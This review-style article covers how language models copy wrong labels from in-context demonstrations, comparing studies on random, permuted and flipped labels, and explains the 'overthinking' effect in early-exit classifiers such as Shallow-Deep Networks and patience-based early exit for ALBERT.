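# How language models copy false in-context demonstrations, and the overthinking phenomenon

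## The basic ideas behind few-shot prompts with wrong labels

A language model can pick up a task from a few demonstrations, which are example inputs with their labels, placed in the prompt before the question. A demonstration is false if its label or reasoning is wrong by the ordinary meaning of the task. When the labels are wrong, the model often gives wrong answers in the same pattern, even to questions it answers correctly without demonstrations. Researchers have measured how often models copy such errors and looked for the point in the computation where the copying begins, but they disagree about whether the copying is a failure.

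In a simple example, a prompt gives the model two film reviews with their labels and asks it to label a third. The labels are correct in one version of the prompt and flipped in the other, meaning that "Positive" and "Negative" are swapped.

| Text in the prompt | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Review: Well-rounded tribute. | Answer: Positive | Answer: Negative |
| Review: Saw how bad this movie was. | Answer: Negative | Answer: Positive |
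| Review: Skip this dreck. | Answer: | Answer: |

The reviews and the layout come from prompts in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied how language models process false demonstrations. A model will usually continue the correct version with "Negative", but "Positive" becomes much more likely after the flipped version. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measured the difference with eight demonstrations per prompt from SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta with eight billion parameters, gave the right label 92.5% of the time after correct demonstrations and 47.4% of the time after flipped ones. It scored 90.4% with an instruction and no demonstrations, so the flipped demonstrations lowered its accuracy on a task it could do without them.

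A score of 47.4% is close to chance, so Llama was far from applying the reversed rule consistently. Other models have followed it more often. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a 2022 model, sixteen demonstrations per class on several two-class tasks. Its average accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so most of its answers followed the reversed rule.

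### Few-shot prompting and in-context learning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it outputs the probability $p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$ of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To produce longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, until the probabilities fit a large body of text.

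The same machinery can classify inputs. The experimenter writes an instruction $u$, then $k$ demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$, then a new input $x$, and reads $p(y \mid u, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$ for each possible label $y$. In the film example, the experimenter compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" right after the last "Answer:". The procedure treats the demonstrations as ordinary text and does not mark them as reliable. After a run of reversed labels, another reversed label may well be the most likely continuation, so it is open to dispute whether copying the labels is an error.

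*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, made prompting with demonstrations widely known. It distinguishes three settings by the number of demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit in the context window, which for GPT-3 typically meant 10 to 100. None of the three changes the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning, the usual alternative, updates them on a labelled dataset, often with thousands of examples or more. Learning a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. Because the weights don't change, a false demonstration affects only the model's response to the prompt that contains it.

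Brown and colleagues use the word "learning" but leave open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one it met in training. Accuracy on ordinary prompts cannot settle this because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a model can reach the right label in two ways. It can rely on its semantic prior, the tendency to answer by what the label words ordinarily mean, and take only the format from the demonstrations. Or it can infer from the demonstrations which inputs go with which labels. When the labels are flipped, these two methods give different answers, so the share of reversed answers shows how much weight the demonstrations carry. Wei and colleagues also tested prompts with "foo" and "bar" in place of the label words. The semantic prior does not help with these prompts, so the model can only succeed by working out the mapping from the demonstrations.

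### The parts of a transformer

Finding where in the model the wrong answer arises requires looking beyond its behaviour to the main parts of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a running sum. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then adds to that vector one layer at a time. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream. The largest version of GPT-3 had 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

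Every layer has two blocks, and the first contains the attention heads. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. At token $i$ it computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$ (after a rescaling step), the weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and add up to one, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. The weights determine where the head looks. The head computes them by matching the current token's vector against those of the earlier tokens, through a second matrix. $W_{OV}$ determines what the head takes from there and adds to the stream. In the film prompt, a head at the last "Answer:" might put most of its weight on the label that follows an earlier hostile review and add a vector that makes this label more probable. If the label is false, the head has helped to copy an error.

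Such a head needs to find the relevant review, and it can do so using information computed in the layers below it. By the middle of the stack, earlier heads may already have moved information about a review into the vector of the label that follows it. A vector that at first encoded only "Positive" can then encode "Positive, after a hostile review". A head in a late layer can match on this richer description, whereas a head in the first layer can use little more than the words themselves.

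The second block is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. For each token separately, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Because MLPs don't move information between tokens, a demonstration's label can reach the final position only through attention heads, though MLPs can transform the information once it arrives.

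After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector at the last token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can write the logits as a sum with one term for each head and each MLP, since every component only adds to the stream. Two kinds of experiment rely on this structure. Researchers can apply the output step to the stream at an intermediate layer, a method known as the logit lens, to see which label the model would give if it stopped there. They can also ablate a head, replacing its output with zero or with its average, to see how the answer changes. Ablation changes more than that head's term in the sum, because later layers take the altered stream as input and their outputs change as well.

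### Permuted, random and half-correct labels

Flipping is only one way to make labels wrong, and the others test different things. The differences become visible with three classes. Halawi and colleagues use a toy task from earlier work, in which the model sorts words into plant/vegetable, sport and animal. Six demonstrations for such a task could look like this.

| Input | Correct | Permuted | Random | Half-correct |
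|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | plant/vegetable | sport | animal | plant/vegetable |
| garlic | plant/vegetable | sport | plant/vegetable | sport |
| hockey | sport | animal | animal | sport |
| tennis | sport | animal | plant/vegetable | animal |
| horse | animal | plant/vegetable | sport | animal |
| wolf | animal | plant/vegetable | animal | plant/vegetable |

Permuted labels follow a fixed rule. Here every plant gets the label "sport", every sport gets "animal" and every animal gets "plant/vegetable". The labels are all wrong but consistent, and a model that applied the rule to "beet" would answer "sport". With two classes, the only such rule is to swap the two labels, which gives flipped labels.

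Random labels are chosen independently of the input. With three equally likely classes, about a third of the labels are correct by chance, as the labels for "garlic" and "wolf" are in the table. The labels follow no rule that a model could copy, but the label given to a similar word earlier in the prompt can still mislead it.

With half-correct labels, half of the demonstrations carry the true label and half carry the permuted one. One of the two plants is then labeled "plant/vegetable" and the other "sport", but a plant is never labeled "animal", as it could be with random labels. With only two classes, half-correct and random labels are almost the same, so Wei and colleagues treat a prompt with half its labels flipped as equivalent to one with random labels.

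Using three or more classes has the further advantage of helping to distinguish copying from guessing. With two classes, every wrong answer matches the flipped label, so a model that guesses at random appears to follow the demonstrations half of the time. This limits the film review results, where the 52.6% of Llama's answers that matched the flipped labels are all of its wrong answers. With three classes, a model that guesses should spread its errors over both wrong labels, while one that copies should favour the label given by the demonstrations' rule. Krishna Kumar also tested a three-class task, classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and replaced each label with the next in a fixed cycle. On the MNLI dataset, Llama gave the true label in 58.9% of cases and the shifted label in 27.0%, which leaves about 14% for the third label.

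That pattern suggests copying, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a model may confuse some pairs of classes more often than others regardless of the prompt. Halawi and colleagues drew a new permutation for every prompt to even out these differences.

Researchers do not always treat permuted labels as errors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, permuted the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" on sentences from financial news and treated the result as a new mapping for the model to learn. Whether a permuted demonstration is false depends on whether the model is expected to use the labels' usual meanings or the new ones.

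A prompt whose demonstrations all carry the same label is a different case. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all bore the label opposite to the right answer. Accuracy was 12% or lower for every model, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. The lower end is hardly better than chance, so some of the models had little ability to lose. A model can fail here without connecting inputs with labels, because only one word appears in the answer position. Under permuted labels, every class name appears, and the model has to treat inputs of different classes differently to reproduce the error.

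### Two meanings of "overthinking"

Halawi and colleagues (ICLR 2024) looked for the layer at which false demonstrations begin to affect a model's answer. They decoded an answer after each layer and reported that correct and permuted labels lead to similar accuracy in the early layers. From a critical layer onward, accuracy tends to rise after correct demonstrations and fall after false ones. After false demonstrations, an answer from an earlier layer is therefore better than the model's final answer, which they call overthinking. They attributed part of the loss to false induction heads, which are late attention heads that attend to the wrong labels of demonstrations from the same class as the question and make those labels more probable. The name alludes to induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier match for the current text. Removing a few false induction heads reduced the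 accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt but did not close it, and did little damage to accuracy after correct demonstrations. The researchers present these heads as one possible cause of overthinking.

The term "overthinking" came from research on early-exit classifiers, networks that can give an answer before their last layer. It later gained a second meaning in work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) apply it to any reasoning that a model writes after the point where its text is first enough for it to answer correctly. To find that point, they cut the reasoning after each step and append a fixed phrase that forces an answer. They call the overthinking verbose if the final answer is still correct, and harmful if it is wrong.

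Harmful overthinking resembles the effect that Halawi and colleagues describe because an earlier stage gives a better answer than the last, but its stages are points in the model's written reasoning rather than layers. A reasoning model passes through all of its layers for each token it writes, so the length of an answer doesn't show whether late layers made it worse, and even a one-word answer can show the full layer effect. Caldarella and colleagues use the known correct answer to choose the best stopping point for each question, which gives an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve, whereas Halawi and colleagues compare the final layer with a single earlier layer for all the questions in a dataset.

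## What models answer when the example labels are wrong

Researchers first studied false demonstrations by changing the labels in a prompt and counting the model's answers. Their results appear to conflict, mostly because the experiments used different labels, scoring, models and tasks. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that models do almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. A year later, Wei and colleagues found that flipped labels reversed most of text-davinci-002's answers.

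### Random labels and small losses

Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. They tested the two largest models on only six of these datasets. Prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations. The researchers scored classification by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of its items that the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. Macro-F1 averages this score over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

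Each model answered by two methods, which is why the paper speaks of 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the input. The channel method places every label before its input and picks the label that makes the new input most probable:

$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

$$\text{channel: } \arg\max_y\, p(x \mid y_1, x_1, \dots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

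With random labels, nearly all the models scored 0 to 5 points lower, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 further trained on many tasks in few-shot form, lost less than one point. Demonstrations kept most of their benefit even when every label was wrong. MetaICL retained 92% of its improvement over zero-shot prompts in classification, and GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021, retained 97% in multiple choice.

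Min and colleagues concluded that the pairing of inputs with labels contributes little, and they looked for the parts of a demonstration that contribute more. When they replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated news corpus, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four configurations. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points with the direct method and by at most 2 with the channel method. On this account, a model learns from the demonstrations what the inputs look like and which words can serve as answers, but it has already learned in training how the two are connected.

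There were exceptions. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. On Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, it lost nearly 14 with random labels. Min and colleagues also note that GPT-2, GPT-J and a third model did not do significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets when they answered by the direct method. A model already near chance has little accuracy to lose, so wrong labels look harmless in these cases.

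### Sensitivity to the share of correct labels

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets hides large differences between them. They ran GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on 17 classification datasets and used accuracy as their main score. For each dataset they varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the resulting performance $y$:

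$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The label-correctness sensitivity, $\beta_1$, is the slope of a line fitted to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. On SST-2, GPT-J scored 49.4%, 61.7%, 59.4%, 75.8% and 90.3% as the share of correct labels rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points, which gives a slope of about 0.38. The average slope over all 17 datasets was 0.309, so accuracy falls by about 31 points on average when the labels go from all correct to all wrong. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest on a hate speech dataset built from posts on a white supremacist forum.

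A second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, expresses the loss from random labels as a share of what correct demonstrations add to the zero-shot score:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, GPT-J scored 49.2% with correct labels, 28.1% with random ones and 21.6% without demonstrations. The ratio is about 0.77, so roughly three quarters of the gain from demonstrations depended on correct labels. Yoo and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, which hides how far random labels can push accuracy below the score without demonstrations. On SST-2, for example, GPT-J scored 75.5% without demonstrations and only 53.6% with random labels.

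The same researchers also replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, numbers or words, but gave all inputs of one class the same label. Models did better with these consistent labels than with real labels assigned at random, so they must have used the pairing between inputs and labels. In a later version of their paper, Min and colleagues acknowledged that datasets may behave differently, and cited the finding that wrong labels can substantially lower classification performance.

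Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, partly agree with both positions. They varied the number of demonstrations up to the most that fit in a prompt and examined the models' probabilities as well as their answers. Models used the labels and could even learn new tasks from them, but the associations between inputs and labels from training never disappeared completely, however many demonstrations contradicted them. Extra instructions in the prompt reduced this effect but are unlikely to remove it. Even text-davinci-002, which mostly followed flipped labels, gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the ordinary answer when the labels were correct.

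Krishna Kumar interprets small models' resistance to flipped labels the same way and cites earlier work in which replacing the label word "positive" with "great" changed accuracy by tens of points. The replacement would hardly matter if models treated labels as arbitrary symbols.

### Permuted labels and copying

Halawi and colleagues tested the effect of false labels on 14 text classification datasets, with topics from film reviews to medical questions. They used 11 models: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama 2 7B, and instruction-tuned versions of the first three. For every model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts per setting, each with its own demonstrations. The prompts held up to 40 demonstrations, or 20 for GPT-2 XL, which has a shorter context window. They drew all classes with equal probability, so permuting the labels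 did not change the expected frequency of each label.

The accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations tended to grow with the number of demonstrations. For GPT-J, the gap had reached the following values at 40 demonstrations.

| Labels in the prompt | Share of wrong labels | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted | All | 0.28 |
| Random | Half with two classes, more with several | 0.15 |
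| Half-correct | Half | 0.12 |

Halving the share of wrong labels removed somewhat more than half of the gap. Random labels hurt performance slightly more than half-correct ones, as expected, since a larger share of them are wrong.

To tell copying from guessing, Halawi and colleagues computed a permuted score, which is how often the model chooses the label that the prompt's permutation assigns to the new input. They then divided this score by the rate expected from guessing, which is one third in a task with three labels. In such a task, a model that guesses has a ratio of 1, and a model that gives the permuted label 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.8.

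On the nine datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J's score rose steadily and had doubled after 40 demonstrations. As the false demonstrations accumulated, GPT-J also came to choose the permuted label more often than the other labels, which random errors would not produce. The doubling alone would be weak evidence of copying, because a model that starts out accurate seldom gives any wrong label, so its score begins below 1 and would rise even if the model merely began to guess.

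### Calibrated accuracy

Halawi and colleagues report calibrated accuracies and gaps, which correct for a model's general preference for one label. For example, on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that either do or do not mean the same thing, the model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" for both kinds of pairs.

| Right answer | Probability of "True" | Answer with threshold 0.5 | Answer with threshold 0.75 |
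|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | True | True |
| True | 0.8 | True | True |
| False | 0.7 | True | False |
| False | 0.6 | True | False |

The usual rule counts the model's answer as "True" whenever that label has a probability above 0.5. This happens for all four items, so the model scores 50%. Calibrated accuracy instead counts an item as correct if the right label has a higher probability than that label's median over the dataset. The median probability of "True" is 0.75, and both true items are above it. The median probability of "False" is 0.25, and the two false items, at 0.3 and 0.4, are above that, so the calibrated score is 100%. Calibrated accuracy measures how well the probabilities separate true items from false ones, and here they do so perfectly even though "True" is always the more probable label.

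With $c$ classes, the threshold becomes the $(c-1)/c$ quantile. In a three-class task, for example, the right label's probability must be in the top third of the values that label receives across the dataset. A model whose probabilities are unrelated to the class would succeed a third of the time, the same rate as guessing.

The SST-2 results of Yoo and colleagues show why the correction matters. When all the example labels were wrong, GPT-J apparently gave the same label to almost every review. Its macro-F1 was 33.7, and a model that gives one label to every item in a balanced two-class dataset scores 33.3. Its 49.4% accuracy is therefore not good evidence that it was halfway between following the true rule and the flipped one. Raw accuracy also doesn't show whether its probabilities still distinguished good reviews from bad ones or had begun to rank them in reverse.

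Calibrated results also differ from what a user sees. Calibration needs the model's probabilities for a whole dataset and assumes that the classes are equally common. A person with a single question has no such dataset, and would still see the model in the four-item example answer "True" every time.

### When a label is missing from the prompt

The right answer never appears in Liu's prompts with a single repeated label. The main task was to decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fits a dog or a cat. Three other tasks concerned sentiment, temperature and size. The six models were base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, without instruction tuning.

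The accuracy of 12% or less for prompts in which every label is "cat" covers only the descriptions of dogs. A model that answers "cat" to everything gets all the dogs wrong and all the cats right, so its accuracy over both classes would be 50%. Liu scored only the dogs because including the cats would hide the effect. Liu also checked the reverse case on Pythia models of four sizes. With only "dog" as a label in the demonstrations, the models labelled between 0 and 10% of the cats correctly. Because these figures each cover one class, they are not comparable with the accuracies of Halawi and colleagues, which cover all classes.

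Qwen3-8B's recognition of dogs fell abruptly, from 42% when seven of the eight demonstrations said "cat" to zero when all eight did. One corrective demonstration restored full accuracy when it came just before the question, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. Kossen and colleagues also found that labels closer to the question have more influence.

Part of the collapse is a simple bias toward the label in the prompt. When Liu calibrated Pythia-1B's probabilities to correct for this bias, its accuracy on dogs rose from 0 to 60%. Liu attributes the remaining 40 points to an effect that calibration cannot remove. But Pythia-1B reached only 56% with balanced labels and no calibration, so much of the remainder may be ordinary error.

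Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", spread over the eight demonstrations. Four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on these words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu infers that a model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of possible answers.

The low figure for "dog" is weaker evidence than it seems. In a related task with four animals, three of the models gave the correct word a probability of 0.2% or less without any demonstrations, although it was usually more likely than the other three animal names. A model may give "dog" a low probability because none of the demonstrations use it as a label. At least a third of the probability also went to words outside the nonsense set.

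The four-animal task offers a better test because its labels are ordinary words. When "dog" was missing from the demonstrations, its probability on descriptions of dogs fell by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4 compared with balanced prompts. Pythia-1B then labelled only 1% of the dogs correctly, but Llama-3.2-1B still labelled 44% correctly and Qwen3-8B 46%. Leaving out a label makes it less likely but doesn't always rule it out. This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that models take the set of possible answers from the demonstrations, but it cannot explain the gap under permuted labels, where the demonstrations include every label.

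### Why the results differ

Yoo and colleagues' full results include both large and negligible losses. The rows below differ in model, dataset or score.

| Model and dataset | Score | Correct labels | Random labels | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, SST-2 | Accuracy | 90.3 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, SST-2 | Accuracy | 88.3 | 84.9 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J, hate speech | Accuracy | 80.5 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
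| GPT-J, hate speech | Macro-F1 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-J, medical question pairs | Accuracy | 50.9 | 50.4 | 44.9 |

The main result of Min and colleagues concerns random labels, half of which are correct in a two-class task, while Halawi and colleagues mainly used permuted labels, which are all wrong. Min and colleagues also tested prompts with only wrong labels, but these differ from permuted prompts when a task has three or more classes. They drew each wrong label separately, so two examples of the same class, such as two plants, could receive different wrong labels, leaving no consistent rule for the model to copy.

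On the hate speech data, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 16.5 points but its macro-F1 by only 3.9. The classes in this dataset are very unequal in size. Without demonstrations, GPT-J reached 89.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 47.2, which is what results from giving almost every post the most common label. Labels drawn uniformly at random make the rare classes look common, and a model that then predicts them more often quickly loses accuracy.

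Yoo and colleagues also shuffled the correct labels among the demonstrations, which breaks the pairing of inputs and labels but preserves the label frequencies. GPT-J then scored 87.7%, more than with correct labels. Some of the largest losses in their paper therefore reflect changed label frequencies, including perhaps much of the fall to 14.0%. To test this, they balanced the labels in the demonstrations for several datasets with unequal label frequencies. Sensitivity declined but remained substantial, at 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX. Min and colleagues found a related effect: drawing random labels at their natural frequencies reduced GPT-J's loss with the channel method from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

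Researchers also disagree about which answer to count as correct. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares transformers with state-space models, which carry a summary of earlier text forward instead of attending back to it. It counts the true answer as correct when the example labels are random, but when they are flipped it counts the flipped answer, which Halawi and colleagues would count as an error. By the 2025 paper's standard, all the models it compared learned the flipped tasks that tested contextual understanding. The same standard would turn text-davinci-002's 22.5% accuracy with flipped labels into a 77.5% success rate.

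Random labels lowered GPT-J's score on SST-2 by 36.7 points and GPT-NeoX's by 3.4. These comparisons are noisy because each figure averages only five runs. For example, GPT-NeoX scored 84.9% with random labels and 70.8% with half the labels correct, although the two kinds of prompt are nearly equivalent in a two-class task. Halawi and colleagues used larger samples and confirmed that models differ, though less sharply. In their tests, permuted labels lowered average calibrated accuracy by 28 points for GPT-J, 16 for GPT-NeoX and 12 for GPT-2 XL. In Liu's four-animal task, random labels lowered Pythia-1B's score by 32 points and Llama-3.2-1B's by only 5.

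Sensitivity to wrong labels also depends on how the answer is read out. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method reduces it, and suggest that the probability of a long input depends more on what the model learned in training than on the prompt. On Financial PhraseBank, random labels lowered GPT-J's macro-F1 by nearly 14 points with the channel method in the study by Min and colleagues, and by 36 with the direct method in the reply. Calibration and a more detailed task description also lowered sensitivity.

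GPT-J could not do the medical task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. It scored 50.9% with correct labels, which is about chance, and random labels lowered the score by half a point. Yoo and colleagues found that models generally struggled to reach meaningful accuracy on datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1. Min and colleagues include several such datasets in their averages, and the small losses on these datasets reduce the overall effect of wrong labels.

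## Overthinking in early-exit classifiers

A classifier that gives a wrong final answer may have had the right one at an earlier layer. In *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018, published at ICML 2019), Kaya, Hong and Dumitras found that image-classification networks could label most images correctly partway through, and that some of these correct answers had become errors by the last layer. They called both effects overthinking. The full title of *IDK Cascades* (2017) already ended in "Learning not to Overthink", but Kaya and colleagues applied the word to single inputs and to how a prediction changes between layers.

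### Internal classifiers

An ordinary image classifier has a single output step, which works only with the last layer. To get predictions from earlier layers, Kaya and colleagues attached six internal classifiers at the points where the network has done roughly 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of its computation. Each one shrinks the layer's output by pooling neighbouring values and then applies one fully connected layer, which gives a probability for every class. They kept the design simple so that the internal classifiers would affect what they measured as little as possible.

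They trained the internal classifiers in two ways. One was to freeze an existing network and adjust only the added parts, which leaves the final predictions exactly as they were. The other was to train everything together from scratch, minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \tau_i \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss of internal classifier $i$. The weight $\tau_i$ starts at 0.01 and rises to the share of computation done at that point. Joint training gives more accurate internal classifiers and often a better final one, but it also changes the network under study. Frozen networks are therefore the better evidence on whether ordinary networks overthink.

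### Wasteful and destructive overthinking

Let $y$ be the correct label, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction of internal classifier $i$, and $\hat{y}_{\text{final}}$ the final prediction. A network overthinks on an input if $\hat{y}_i = y$ for some $i$. Overthinking is wasteful because the remaining layers were not needed. It is destructive if the final prediction is wrong, so that $\hat{y}_i = y \neq \hat{y}_{\text{final}}$.

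Kaya and colleagues worked through one case in detail, a frozen VGG-16 network on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Where the right label first appears | Share of test images | Share with a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal classifier 1 | 24% | 3% |
| Internal classifier 2 | 15% | 4% |
| Internal classifier 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Internal classifier 4 | 6% | 2% |
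| Internal classifier 5 | 8% | 3% |
| Internal classifier 6 | 4% | 1% |
| Final classifier | 4% | 0% |
| Nowhere | 25% | 25% |

At least one internal classifier gave the right label for 71% of the images. If the network could stop at the first correct prediction, it would use 43% less computation on average. Its accuracy would also rise from 59% to 75%, because on 16% of the images an earlier classifier was right and the final one was wrong.

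They repeated the calculation on two other datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Images that do not need full depth | Computation saved by perfect stopping | Accuracy lost to the destructive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 73% | 4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 81% | 55% | 13 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 69% | 40% | 14 points |

As tasks get harder, wasteful overthinking becomes less common and destructive overthinking more common. Up to half of a network's errors were destructive cases. *Zero Time Waste* (2021) generalized this share as hindsight improvability, which is the percentage of the inputs a classifier gets wrong that at least one earlier classifier got right. For the final classifier of VGG-16, it is about 39% (16 out of 41).

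These figures are upper limits, because perfect stopping requires knowing the right label. They also count an image as solved if any of seven predictions is correct, even by chance. Chance matters little with 200 classes, but in a two-class task such as labelling film reviews, seven independent random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

A stricter test of overthinking is whether a single earlier layer is more accurate than the last over a whole dataset. Among the four frozen networks on Tiny ImageNet, only for VGG-16 did this hold, with 59.3% accuracy at its sixth internal classifier and 58.6% at its final classifier. In the other three, the later layers corrected more errors than they introduced.

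Kaya and colleagues suspect that late layers pick up details that are irrelevant to the class. They found 46 images that only VGG-16's first internal classifier labelled correctly, and for some of these they mapped which parts of the image influenced each prediction. In a photograph of a partly peeled banana, the first classifier relied on the overall shape, while the final one relied on the exposed tip and predicted "ice cream". A few selected images are not enough to establish this explanation.

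Their experiment with a backdoored network comes closest to false demonstrations. An attacker trained this VGG-16 to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a picture. The network classified 92% of clean images correctly. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final one 12%. As with false demonstrations, something added to the input has little effect in the early layers but changes the answer in the late ones. However, the attacker built the wrong association into the weights, whereas a false demonstration supplies it in the prompt.

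### Stopping when a classifier is confident

In practice, an early-exit network has to decide when to stop without access to the correct label. Kaya and colleagues based this decision on confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to its most likely class. The network stops at the first internal classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold $q$. If none does, it outputs the most confident of all the predictions. Lowering $q$ saves computation but produces more wrong answers.

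The rule worked well against wasteful overthinking. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four of the eight jointly trained networks exceeded the original accuracy with at most half the computation, and all eight at least matched it with at most three quarters. The rule did much less to prevent destructive overthinking. With frozen weights, it raised VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 58.6% to at most 60.4%, although perfect stopping would have reached 75%. Joint training raised accuracy to 63.4%, but that network's sixth internal classifier alone reached 63.1%, so most of the gain came from the training.

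Confidence fails here because the correct internal predictions that later disappear rarely have high confidence. Their average confidence was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct internal predictions, so the network does not stop at them. *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) calls this a delayed exit and calls stopping on a wrong answer a premature exit. The backdoored network was an easier case, and setting $q = 0.8$ raised its accuracy on images with the white square from 12% to 84%.

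### Stopping when layers agree

In 2020 several groups brought early exit to BERT, a transformer that researchers fine-tune to classify text. *DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang et al., 2020) saved up to about 40% of the running time with little loss of quality. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2020) also examined accuracy, mainly in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in all its layers. On the sentence pairs of MRPC, ALBERT's predictions kept growing more confident with depth, but its error rate rose after layer 10 of 12, so high confidence was a poor sign that a late answer was right.

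Their rule, patience-based early exit, looks for agreement instead. Each layer has a trained internal classifier, and a counter records how often the prediction has stayed the same:

$$cnt_i = \begin{cases} cnt_{i-1} + 1 & \text{if layers } i \text{ and } i-1 \text{ predict the same label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model stops when the counter reaches a preset number $t$, the patience. If it never does, the final classifier decides. Suppose the right label for a review is "Negative" and the first five layers give these predictions:

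| Layer | Prediction | Confidence | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | Positive | 0.93 | 0 |
| 3 | Negative | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | Negative | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | Negative | 0.85 | 2 |

A confidence rule with a threshold of 0.9 stops at layer 2 with the wrong answer. With a patience of 2, the model continues to layer 5 and gives the right one.

With a patience of $t = 6$, ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, rose from 84.4 to 85.1 on the development data and from 80.4 to 80.9 on the test data. Accuracy peaked at a patience of 6 or 7. A few layers can agree by accident if $t$ is too small, while too large a value sends more inputs to the final classifier, which has the overthinking problem. Patience also helped against an automated attack that makes small changes to the text. On SNLI, a dataset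 about whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT's accuracy under attack was 5.5% without patience-based exit and 19.3% with it.

Avoiding overthinking is only one possible reason for the gains. An answer shared by seven classifiers benefits from something like a vote, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and training the internal classifiers jointly may also have improved the model. BERT's accuracy, however, fell from 84.5% to 83.6% on MNLI and from 92.1% to 92.0% on SST-2. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's intermediate layers were a poor fit for the added classifiers because those layers had never been connected to an output step during pretraining.

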